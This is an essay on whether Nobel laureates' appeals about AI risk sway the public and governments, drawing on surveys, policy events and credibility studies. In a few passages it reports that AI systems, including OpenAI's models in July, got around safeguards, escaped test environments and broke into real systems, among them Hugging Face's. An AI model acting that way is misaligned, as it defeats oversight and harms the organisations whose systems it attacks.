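The groups are small, and the 20% of experts is only two people. But if newcomers are the easiest to persuade, a famous name could change opinion indirectly, by bringing in people who would never have gone to hear an unknown researcher and who would then be persuaded by the argument. Most of Soares's audience already knew the subject fairly well, so it was nearly the opposite of the audience a celebrity might attract.

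### What the warning is about

If the speaker makes little difference, campaigners might do better to focus on the subject of the message. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 American adults, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Having to choose stopped them from giving every message a high score.

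Messages about jobs did best, closely followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest participants, which might encourage the disarmament groups behind the Rome Declaration.

Trippenbach and colleagues also varied the tactic within each theme. For jobs and children, messages that described a concrete risk did better than those that appealed to consensus or to what other people think. A list of eminent signatories is an appeal to consensus. But the theme mattered more than the tactic, and none of the messages came from a named speaker.

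The method only ranks the messages, so it can't show that warnings about extinction fail. They might have moved people, but less than the other messages did. Participants also reported what they thought would make them act, which often doesn't predict what people do. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the ranking to people avoiding thoughts of death and struggling to imagine exponential growth, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested those explanations on AI. Coxon's posts, which were about extinction, suggest that the subject can hold a huge audience when it involves a person and a quarrel.

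People can believe the warning even if they rank it low as a call to action. The Observatory's participants raised their estimates after hearing about extinction, and so did Hoes and Gilardi's readers, who saw only headlines with no famous names. In Wilson's pilot study, 52% of readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 56% more supportive of federal regulation. The article relied on an analogy about a young person in business rather than on a prizewinner's authority.

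*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants, reports that fear and the credibility of the message did most to raise people's sense of risk. Convincing people that regulation would work seemed even more important for winning their support for it. Laureates who sign a vague text to keep a coalition together give up the chance to explain how regulation would work.

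On this evidence, the economists' statement had a better subject for mobilising the public than the Statement on Superintelligence, regardless of which had the more famous signatories. But the economists' statement said little about what anyone should do, and would probably have been more persuasive if it had proposed a policy that readers could picture working.

### An experiment with a laureate

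No published experiment appears to have compared a Nobel laureate with other speakers on the risks of AI. It would not be hard to run. The main obstacle is honesty, since researchers shouldn't put words in a real person's mouth, and the red lines call offers a way around it. Hinton, Ressa and many less famous AI researchers all signed the same text. A researcher could show everyone the same passage and truthfully name a different signatory to each of six randomly chosen groups:

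1. Hinton, described as a Nobel laureate in physics
2. Hinton, described as a scientist who left Google to speak freely
3. Hinton, described only as a computer scientist
4. Ressa, described as a Nobel Peace laureate
5. an AI researcher whom few people know
6. nobody

Comparing the three descriptions of Hinton would separate the effect of the prize from that of the sacrifice, because the man and his words would stay the same. Comparing Ressa with the unknown researcher would show whether the public prefers moral standing or technical knowledge. Participants would have to say at the end whether they had recognised the name, because anyone who already knew that Hinton had won a Nobel Prize would distort the results for the second and third groups.

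The researcher should first measure attention by showing people a page of ten headlines and recording whether they open the one about AI. Those who read the passage would then estimate the risk, rank AI against issues such as housing and health care, and choose whether to write to their representative. Comparing their responses with those of a seventh group that read nothing would show how much effect the passage itself had.

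Such an experiment would need to be much larger than most of those so far. Suppose people's estimates of the risk typically vary by 25 points around the average, and a laureate's name adds three. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, each group would need:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 3² ≈ 1,090 people

Seven groups would require about 7,600 people. With 50 people in each group, as in the Observatory's tests, the researcher could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 14 points, which is more than double the average effect of the Observatory's videos and articles.

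The researcher should also ask everyone again a month later. The Observatory did not do this, but it cites earlier work suggesting that about half of such effects persist. A laureate's name might help people remember the warning even if it makes no difference at first.

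## Whether governments act on laureates' appeals

Governments now do so much about AI that some decision follows almost any appeal, and campaigners can usually find one that looks like a response. To credit an appeal with a decision, they need four things:

1. a demand clear enough that a government could refuse it
2. a later decision that matches the demand
3. a trace linking the two, such as a citation, a meeting or a person who worked on both texts
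4. a reason to think the decision would not have come anyway

People most often forget to ask whether the government would have acted without the appeal. In September 2022, two weeks after Maria Ressa and Dmitry Muratov published their ten-point plan, the European Commission proposed a law to protect journalists from spyware and political interference. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised the law a year earlier, although the timing made it look like a response to the plan.

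In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Twenty months later, the laureates in Rome asked for much the same thing. The Rome Declaration was therefore not the source of the idea, though it might deserve some credit if the two countries ever write their agreement into a treaty.

Other appeals are too vague for anyone to tell whether governments have acted on them. The Elders asked governments in March 2026 to manage AI urgently, and "We Must Act Now", a statement by economists, called for research and a start on new institutions. Nearly any government can say it is doing these things. The Statement on Superintelligence makes a much clearer demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and no government has adopted one.

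This method will miss some influence. A minister who changed her mind over dinner with a laureate may never mention it, so the lack of a trace is only weak evidence that the appeal had no effect. It is stronger evidence if governments miss a deadline that the appeal set.

### The red lines call

The signatories of the red lines call wanted international red lines in operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. By early December, governments had not agreed on any or begun negotiating them.

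When Ressa announced the appeal, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* described it as a meaningful step towards consensus but expected little concrete to follow, mainly because of American opposition. The Trump administration had already complained, in its AI Action Plan, that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. Two days after Ressa spoke, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump himself had offered the General Assembly a narrower proposal, which would set no new limits on AI but would use it to help verify that countries were obeying the existing ban on biological weapons.

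Governments had a good opportunity to take up the idea at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Instead, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a voluntary, non-binding declaration on sharing the benefits of AI (LatestLY, 2026). Its seven themes, which the hosts called "chakras", included economic growth, energy efficiency, and secure and trusted AI.

By September 2026 leaders were much more worried. On the 21st, almost exactly a year after Ressa's announcement, 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement, which the President of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and they ask UN members to explore creating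 an institution that could set standards, help with verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

A capability threshold resembles a red line, but crossing it triggers a meeting rather than being prohibited. The leaders cited warnings from "leading scientists and executives" and recent cases in which AI systems had got around safeguards and broken into real systems, but they did not mention red lines or any laureates. OpenAI's models had done this in July, so the leaders had an obvious reason to act without an appeal from anyone.

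The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) pointed out that the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, had not joined them. The next day Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the president of the Future of Life Institute.

On 25 November, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Some countries may have disliked the wording more than the idea. But fewer than half of those taking part voted for a text about discussions, which suggests that an enforced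 list of prohibitions is a long way off.

The EU has some red lines of its own, but they did not result from the appeal. Its AI Act has prohibited a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, since February 2025, seven months before the appeal.

### Pacing the Frontier

The leaders' September statement probably owes something to an earlier appeal, though that appeal came from AI company employees. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, said that "to realize AI's potential, industry, government, and society at large" might need a way to gain time to address "emerging risks" and "strengthen oversight". Eight weeks later the leaders wrote that "to realise AI's potential, industry, governments and society must act now", and they too mentioned "emerging risks" and a need to "strengthen oversight".

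The shared opening is harder to attribute to chance than "strengthen oversight", which two groups could have written independently. Somebody who worked on the leaders' text had very likely read the employees' letter. The words "must act now" also match the title of the economists' statement, but campaigners have used that phrase for many causes over decades, so the match is very weak evidence of borrowing.

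Other events at the UN that week followed the same pattern. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. Aguirre recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council the next day. One of them runs the company whose models had escaped in July, and another runs the company those models attacked. A year earlier, Ressa had spoken at a ceremony in the General Assembly hall.

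Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter at once, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). But the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several chief scientists, so to a large extent the companies' leaders were themselves asking the government for help. The endorsements are therefore little evidence of whether companies listen to their staff.

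The American government's response is harder to judge. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret* that on 5 August the White House was working with AI companies on confidential safety measures, and members of Congress were attacking its strategy as "ad-hoc". On 29 September the administration announced an executive order on superintelligence and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

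The employees' letter could explain the timing, but so could other causes. The letter came less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came three weeks before the executive order. The Washington Examiner credited Coxon with starting the new push for AI reform. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated". His hostile response suggests that the warning was hard to ignore, since people in power don't usually bother to explain away warnings they can ignore.

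The employees wanted an international effort, which Trump came close to refusing in his September speech. A domestic accord might still produce some of the tools for pacing AI, such as better ways of testing models, but it wouldn't give China any reason to slow down.

Overall, governments responded more to the insiders than to the laureates. Leaders probably borrowed the insiders' words, and the Security Council listened to their bosses. Part of the reason is surely that governments depend on the insiders' companies for information and buy their products. They don't depend on the laureates in this way, so the comparison doesn't show that insiders argue better. Some of the insiders also had a more modest aim than changing policy immediately. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may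 be necessary, and it has probably done so.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact".

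At first sight this is what the Rome participants wanted. Each of the Compact's four subjects has some counterpart in their declaration, but each also has one in the leaders' September statement, which Britain did not sign:

| Manchester Compact | Leaders' statement, September 2026 | Rome Declaration, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Human direction, oversight and control of AI | Human control of nuclear launches; the means to halt automated self-improvement |
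| Disclosure of risks and incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Publication of the principles that guide models |
| Independent checks | Independent evaluation before release | Evaluations by developers and outsiders |
| Beneficial use | No wider gap between countries in access to AI's benefits | Sharing of AI's benefits |

Almost everyone who writes about AI governance asks for these four things, so a match on them is weak evidence of influence. A match on rarer demands would be better evidence. The Rome participants also asked for a treaty on AI in nuclear command systems, legal liability for developers who break their published principles, and the means for a coordinated slowdown, but none of these is among the Compact's four subjects.

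No known citation, meeting or shared drafter links Burnham's proposal to the Rome Declaration or to Pope Leo's encyclical. Britain also had its own reasons to propose something. It held the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, has a government institute that tests frontier models, and needs a theme for its G20 presidency.

The Compact is also only a plan. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. Burnham could introduce a bill without other countries' consent, and it would bind companies in Britain whatever those countries did.

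### Autonomous weapons

Peace laureates have campaigned against autonomous weapons longer than on any other AI issue, and with a much clearer demand. On 12 May 2014, twenty of them, including Jody Williams, backed a preemptive ban on such weapons. The next day, states opened their first UN meeting on the subject in Geneva, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014).

The laureates' statement calling for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons can't have caused the meeting, because governments had scheduled it the previous November. The statement, reproduced in Afri's *Nobel Peace Laureates Call for Preemptive Ban on Autonomous Weapons*, credited non-governmental organisations, whose campaign the laureates said had helped to "spur governments to begin discussions". But Williams also belonged to the Nobel Women's Initiative, which helped to found that campaign in 2013. Laureates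 can therefore reasonably claim to have helped put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda, though more by organising the campaign than by signing the statement.

Laureates' influence on government decisions is much harder to find. In 2023, 164 states supported the first resolution on autonomous weapons put to a vote in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number as 163 in 2026. Campaigners had won over nearly every state they could before the first vote. The United States changed its vote from yes in 2023 to no in 2025.

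These resolutions are not binding. The talks that could have led to binding rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have joined. Guterres had wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026. In September Juan Manuel Santos's group, The Elders, co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments and several other organisations. Ministers and UN officials at the forum urged states to start negotiating a treaty in November.

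When the convention's members met in Geneva that month, nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Over five days the text got weaker and weaker. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes:

| Time | What states would agree to do |
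|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or possibly "consider and formulate", a protocol or some other instrument |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, about 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

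Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, blames mainly Russia, and says the United States helped it. Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less positively. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also quotes the remark "Diplomats are very slow" from Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, which had proposed negotiations.

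The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Even if each of the 128 countries were 99% likely to accept a text, and they decided independently, there would be only about a 28% chance that all of them accepted it. If Russia objects, the support of the other 127 governments is not enough to adopt a text. It would be unfair to call this a failure of persuasion by the laureates, since most countries supported their position.

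Løvold now recommends that states look outside the convention. The obvious alternative is a separate treaty, which is how campaigners got landmines banned. Such a treaty might come quite quickly, but the countries building the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not join. Time also matters more than it did in 2014. Activists say drones that can strike targets on their own have already been used in some conflicts, so the laureates' original aim of a ban before deployment may be out of reach.

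### SB 1047 and the Kennedy letter

International talks can fail for so many reasons that they are a poor test of laureates' influence. Two American decisions had a clearer result.

California's Senate Bill 1047 applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the bill in August 2024, along with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies and more than a hundred actors, directors and other people in entertainment asked the governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, but Newsom vetoed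 it on 29 September.

Hinton won his Nobel Prize nine days later, so the case shows only how much influence he had as a scientist without it. The prize probably wouldn't have changed the result. Newsom said he objected to the bill's design because it targeted models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He also had to consider large employers. Insiders had no more success than Hinton this time, perhaps because their companies opposed them. In 2026, when their companies agreed with them, they were received much more warmly.

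In an appeal unrelated to AI, 77 laureates in medicine, chemistry, physics and economics asked the Senate in December 2024 to reject Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's nominee for health secretary, who had long attacked vaccines. The Senate confirmed him on 13 February 2025 by 52 votes to 48.

The 47 senators in the Democratic caucus all voted against Kennedy, as they almost certainly would have without a letter. Kennedy's opponents also needed four of the 53 Republicans, because the vice president could break a tie. Mitch McConnell was the only Republican who voted no, and he talked about surviving polio as a child when explaining his vote. Bill Cassidy, a Republican doctor who had openly worried about Kennedy's views on vaccines, voted yes after Kennedy made him promises about vaccine policy.

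This is a worse sign for laureates than the veto. Nearly five times as many laureates took part as signed "We Must Act Now", and those in medicine, at least, were well qualified to judge claims about vaccines. Their request was simple and the date of the vote was known, but senators mostly voted with their parties. Laureates who warn about AI have one advantage, because the subject doesn't yet divide Republicans from Democrats so neatly. If that changes, a list of eminent names will probably matter less.

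Two failures are too few to show how often laureates' appeals succeed. People also remember a public defeat more easily than a bill that passed with little publicity after a laureate spoke to the committee chair.

### Slow change

Defenders of the appeals can reply that a year or two is too short a time to judge their effect. In their view, laureates shift the Overton window, the range of policies a politician can propose without looking foolish, and the decisions come later.

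*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account of how this could work. In its model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state's choice depends partly on how bad its leaders think the catastrophe would be.

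A much simpler version shows why that matters. Suppose that winning is worth 1 point to a state, losing is worth nothing and a catastrophe costs *C* points. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later. If only one races, it has a 90% chance of winning, provided there is no catastrophe. It can then expect:

- from pausing: 0.5
- from racing: 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15*C* = 0.765 − 0.15*C*

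Pausing is better when *C*, how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good victory would be, is above about 1.8. A leader who thinks *C* is 1.5 will race, and one who thinks it is 2 will pause. A laureate who moved a president's estimate from 1.5 to 2 would have changed the decision, even if the president never mentioned the laureate. But this assumes the state trusts its rival to pause. In the full model, two states that are nearly level will both race if they don't fear a catastrophe enough.

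Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. These show what signatories and the public think, but their model depends on what leaders think. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised several of the letters. The team also accepts that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium.

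After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts, led partly by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, used the group's report to write a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law can be traced to Wiener's persistence and the expert group's work. Hinton's support may have helped keep the idea under consideration, but nobody has shown that it did.

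International opinion has also shifted. In 2023 many people thought it eccentric to ask for a pause in AI development, but in 2026 the UN secretary-general called for responsible pacing. Politicians would probably have become more willing to discuss a slowdown even without the laureates' appeals, because AI improved enormously over those three years and some systems escaped from their test environments.

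Researchers could use unusual wording to separate the laureates' influence from other influences on governments. The Rome participants asked for a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", and researchers could search official documents to see whether that phrase appears first in countries whose diplomats or politicians were in Rome. Interviews and archives would be better evidence. Historians used them to trace the idea of sealed seismic stations from scientists' meetings to the Kremlin, but they had to wait decades for the documents.

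Campaigners could also test a laureate's influence with an experiment. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a group that requested meetings with 191 congressional offices, and randomly varied whether the offices knew the attendees were donors. When the offices knew, members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to take part. A group concerned about AI could do the same with a laureate willing to attend a random half of its meetings. It could then count who came and, a year later, how many of them had sponsored a bill.

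Campaigners' simplest step would be to make predictions. Someone who believes the red lines call is working slowly could name the governments they expect to support a binding agreement by 2030, and say what result would count as failure. Without a date, vetoes and missed deadlines cannot disprove the claim that appeals work slowly.

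## Whether advocacy costs the speaker credibility

A public appeal can make people less willing to believe the speaker next time, even if it changes no law. Many scientists worry about this. *Advocacy*, a paper based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear that colleagues will doubt their objectivity. No published study appears to have measured either effect for laureates who warn about AI. The closest evidence concerns climate scientists, a scientific journal and a pope.

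### Supporting a policy and supporting a candidate

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University invented a scientist called Dr Dave Wilson. They showed American adults his biography and one of six Facebook posts. The mildest reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had recently passed 400 parts per million, and the strongest recommended particular policies. Participants then rated his competence, integrity and goodwill.

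Wilson's credibility did not fall when he urged action on climate change, or even when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants, according to one of the researchers in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* It fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then "only slightly", according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. The team concluded in its 2017 publication that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* quotes that conclusion and gives the sample size as 1,235.

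A single Facebook post by a stranger is a weak test of whether advocacy harms credibility, and none of the posts was partisan. Conservatives also found Wilson less credible than other people did, whether or not he advocated anything.

Some of the same researchers later tested other topics with 2,453 Americans. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) compared the credibility of scientists who only gave information with that of scientists who also recommended a solution. Recommending a controversial solution lowered credibility for flu (−0.38), raised it for severe weather (+0.26) and made almost no difference for climate change, according to the corrected figures in *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019). Much of the effect depended on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

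Taking sides in an election is much riskier. In October 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 Americans and randomly chose half of them to read a summary of the endorsement. The other half read about Nature's new visual design. These are the differences the endorsement made, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), among the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Trump:

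| Trust that | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Nature is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Nature is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| American scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| American scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

Of the gains among Biden supporters, only the first is too large to put down to chance.

The loss of trust also changed what people did. Zhang offered all participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had not seen the endorsement asked for Nature's article, and the share was 14.2 percentage points lower among those who had. The study took place during the Delta surge, when people had good reason to want the information. The endorsement did not detectably help Biden, since neither group changed its mind about which candidate handled the pandemic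 better.

The experiment took place in a single session, so the distrust may have faded within days. The summary also contained Nature's criticism of Trump's record, and Zhang can't say whether it would have done the same damage without the endorsement. Still, the contrast with Wilson is large. Wilson asked for something that people of either party could in principle support, whereas Nature told Trump's supporters that they were backing the wrong candidate.

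More recent work suggests that scientists lose more credibility the more strongly they express their politics. In *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg showed invented academic profiles to 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists. Respondents found politically neutral scientists the most credible and trusted the others less the stronger their political posts were. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, people rated activist scientists as less competent and more hypocritical than other scientists. The effects were small in the first study and medium-sized in the second, which tested disruptive activism. Disruptive activism also lowered trust in the scientist's whole field.

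The laureates' appeals on AI are more like Wilson's posts than Nature's editorial, because they advocate policies and don't endorse candidates. But Zhang notes that 81 American laureates endorsed Biden in 2020 and 82 endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024. In October 2024, Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu were among 23 economics laureates who called Harris's economic plans far better than Trump's. Both signed the red lines call eleven months later. A Republican who remembers the economists' letter may reasonably wonder whether the red lines call is partisan too.

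### Pope Francis and the climate

Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, a letter calling action on climate change a moral duty, on 18 June 2015. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) examined how conservative Catholics responded when their church and their political allies disagreed. The study analysed 2,755 telephone interviews with Americans, half from the week before the letter and half from the two weeks after it.

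Conservative Catholics who had heard of Pope Francis's letter found him less credible on climate change than those who had not, while liberal Catholics who had heard of it found him more credible. In the sample as a whole, the standardised coefficient for the interaction between awareness and political leaning was −0.14, an effect size that Li and colleagues call small. On average, people who knew about the letter found Francis slightly more credible, so he lost credibility mainly among conservatives, who most needed persuading.

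This was a survey, not an experiment, so people with strong views on the climate may have been more likely to notice the letter. To check, Li and colleagues looked at 602 people they had interviewed both before and after its release. Those who learned of the letter between interviews did not become significantly more polarised about climate change, but they again seemed to adjust their opinion of the Pope to fit their politics. Conservative Catholics may have been more reluctant to do this than other conservatives, which suggests that loyalty to a messenger partly protects the messenger's credibility.

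Some Republican politicians objected to Pope Francis speaking about climate change. Jeb Bush said he did not take economic policy from his pope, and Rick Santorum, a former senator, recommended "leaving science to scientists". This resembles philosophers' objection to experts who make judgments outside their fields, but most climate scientists agreed with Francis. A laureate without technical training who warns about AI can expect the same objection from people who would not listen to AI researchers either.

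AI is an easier subject for Pope Leo's letter than climate change was in 2015, as long as AI doesn't divide Americans by party in the same way.

### What the public wants from scientists

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. When asked whether scientists should actively advocate specific policies, 23% disagreed. About a quarter typically chose the middle of the scale on questions about scientists' public role, so roughly half probably supported advocacy. Right-leaning people and conservatives were less supportive.

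Americans look more divided when a pollster gives them a clear alternative. Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (2024) found that in October 2024, 51% said scientists should take an active role in debates about policy on scientific issues, while 48% said they should establish the facts and stay out of those debates. Only 43% thought scientists made better policy decisions on such issues than other people. Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) reports that 67% of Democrats wanted scientists to take part, compared with 35% of Republicans.

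Distrust of scientists explains only some of that reluctance. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that a year later, 65% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest. Many Republicans evidently trust scientists but would still prefer them to stay out of policy. *There is not one public* cites earlier research in which people were more willing to give scientists influence if they thought the scientists were acting for the public rather than for themselves.

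These surveys asked what people want in general, which may not predict how they react to a particular scientist. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, tested this more directly by giving 996 Dutch adults an article by an invented professor on replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version he stuck to the facts, and in the other he told readers to remove their tiles and said he had removed his own. Readers of the second version found him slightly more credible, mainly because they thought him more caring. The effect depended a little on existing beliefs, as people less worried about the climate tended to trust him less when he advocated.

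As van Sebille and colleagues note, garden tiles are about as uncontroversial as a policy issue gets. The professor kept his credibility when he urged the article's readers to remove their tiles, but his urging made them no more inclined to do it, so it is not clear that his advocacy achieved anything.

None of this research covered peace laureates. People don't expect neutrality from a woman who won a prize for campaigning, so another campaign may damage her credibility less than it would damage a physicist's.

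### Hinton and the radiologists

A speaker can also lose credibility by being wrong, as Hinton was about radiologists. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" and predicted that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten.

Both periods are now over. Software became good at finding particular problems in scans, and by 2025 American regulators had cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology, far more than for any other specialty. But hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. American training programmes offered a record number of places that year. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and answer for mistakes, and when scans become quicker to read, doctors may order more of them. Training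 takes about five years after medical school in the United States, so hospitals that had followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would have started running short of new specialists in about 2021.

Critics often cite Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists. Gary Marcus opened a 2022 essay with it to argue that deep learning's champions promise too much. Nvidia's Jensen Huang uses radiology as evidence that AI creates work, and Noah Smith cites the remark to argue against attempts to steer AI.

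Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a fair defence of his forecast that software would get better at reading scans, but not of his advice to stop training radiologists, because that advice was about their whole job.

Hinton's mistake about radiologists was to infer what hospitals would do with a program directly from what it could do. He makes the same inference when he now predicts mass unemployment, so listeners should trust him less on that subject. His warning that people may lose control of very capable AI depends less on how employers behave. It does depend on how fast the technology improves, and his views on that have held up much better since 2016.

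Nobody has measured how much the remark hurt his credibility. The damage can't have been ruinous, since he is still probably the most quoted scientist on the dangers of AI.

Warnings of catastrophe raise a harder problem, because they can look like failed predictions when they aren't. Suppose a laureate puts the chance of an AI disaster within ten years at 10%. A listener thinks this equally likely to be right or to be nonsense, with a true risk of zero. Ten years pass and nothing happens. The laureate thought this outcome 90% likely, so the listener's belief that the laureate was right should fall only from 50% to:

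(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

A laureate who gives a probability that AI will kill everyone is being more honest than one who says "soon", but can't count on the public to judge the forecast correctly. If it doesn't happen, many listeners will remember that a famous person said it would.

### Ties to industry

Two peace laureates took opposite positions towards Facebook (now Meta) in 2020. Tawakkol Karman, a Yemeni journalist who shared the 2011 prize, joined the Oversight Board that Facebook had created to review its decisions about users' posts. Facebook put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board and its members. A few months later Maria Ressa, who had not yet won her prize, joined a group of critics who called themselves the Real Facebook Oversight Board.

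| | Karman | Ressa |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Oversight Board | Real Facebook Oversight Board |
| Who set it up | Facebook | Campaigners against Facebook |
| Power over the company | Binding rulings on individual posts; advice on policy | None |
| Obvious reason for doubt | The company's money pays the members | The members had already made up their minds |

Ressa is the easier of the two to believe when she says the company is dangerous, since she gains nothing from its goodwill. But her news site, Rappler, had been one of Facebook's fact-checking partners in the Philippines since 2018, and Facebook pays such partners. Karman is in a better position to get a post restored. Many people would also find harsh criticism of Meta more striking from her, because they would not expect it from a member of the board.

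The loudest objections to Karman's appointment concerned her alleged links to the Muslim Brotherhood rather than Facebook's money. The accusation came from commentators in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments all ban the Islamist movement. She called the criticism a smear campaign. As with Nature's endorsement, her reputation suffered most among people who saw her as an opponent.

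Of the AI laureates who warn about the technology, Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, while Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. Hinton's departure was less dramatic than his admirers make it sound. He was 75, gave his age as another reason for leaving, and praised Google for acting "very responsibly". He had also already made a fortune by selling his AI start-up to Google in 2013. But listeners no longer have to wonder whether he is holding something back because he works for Google.

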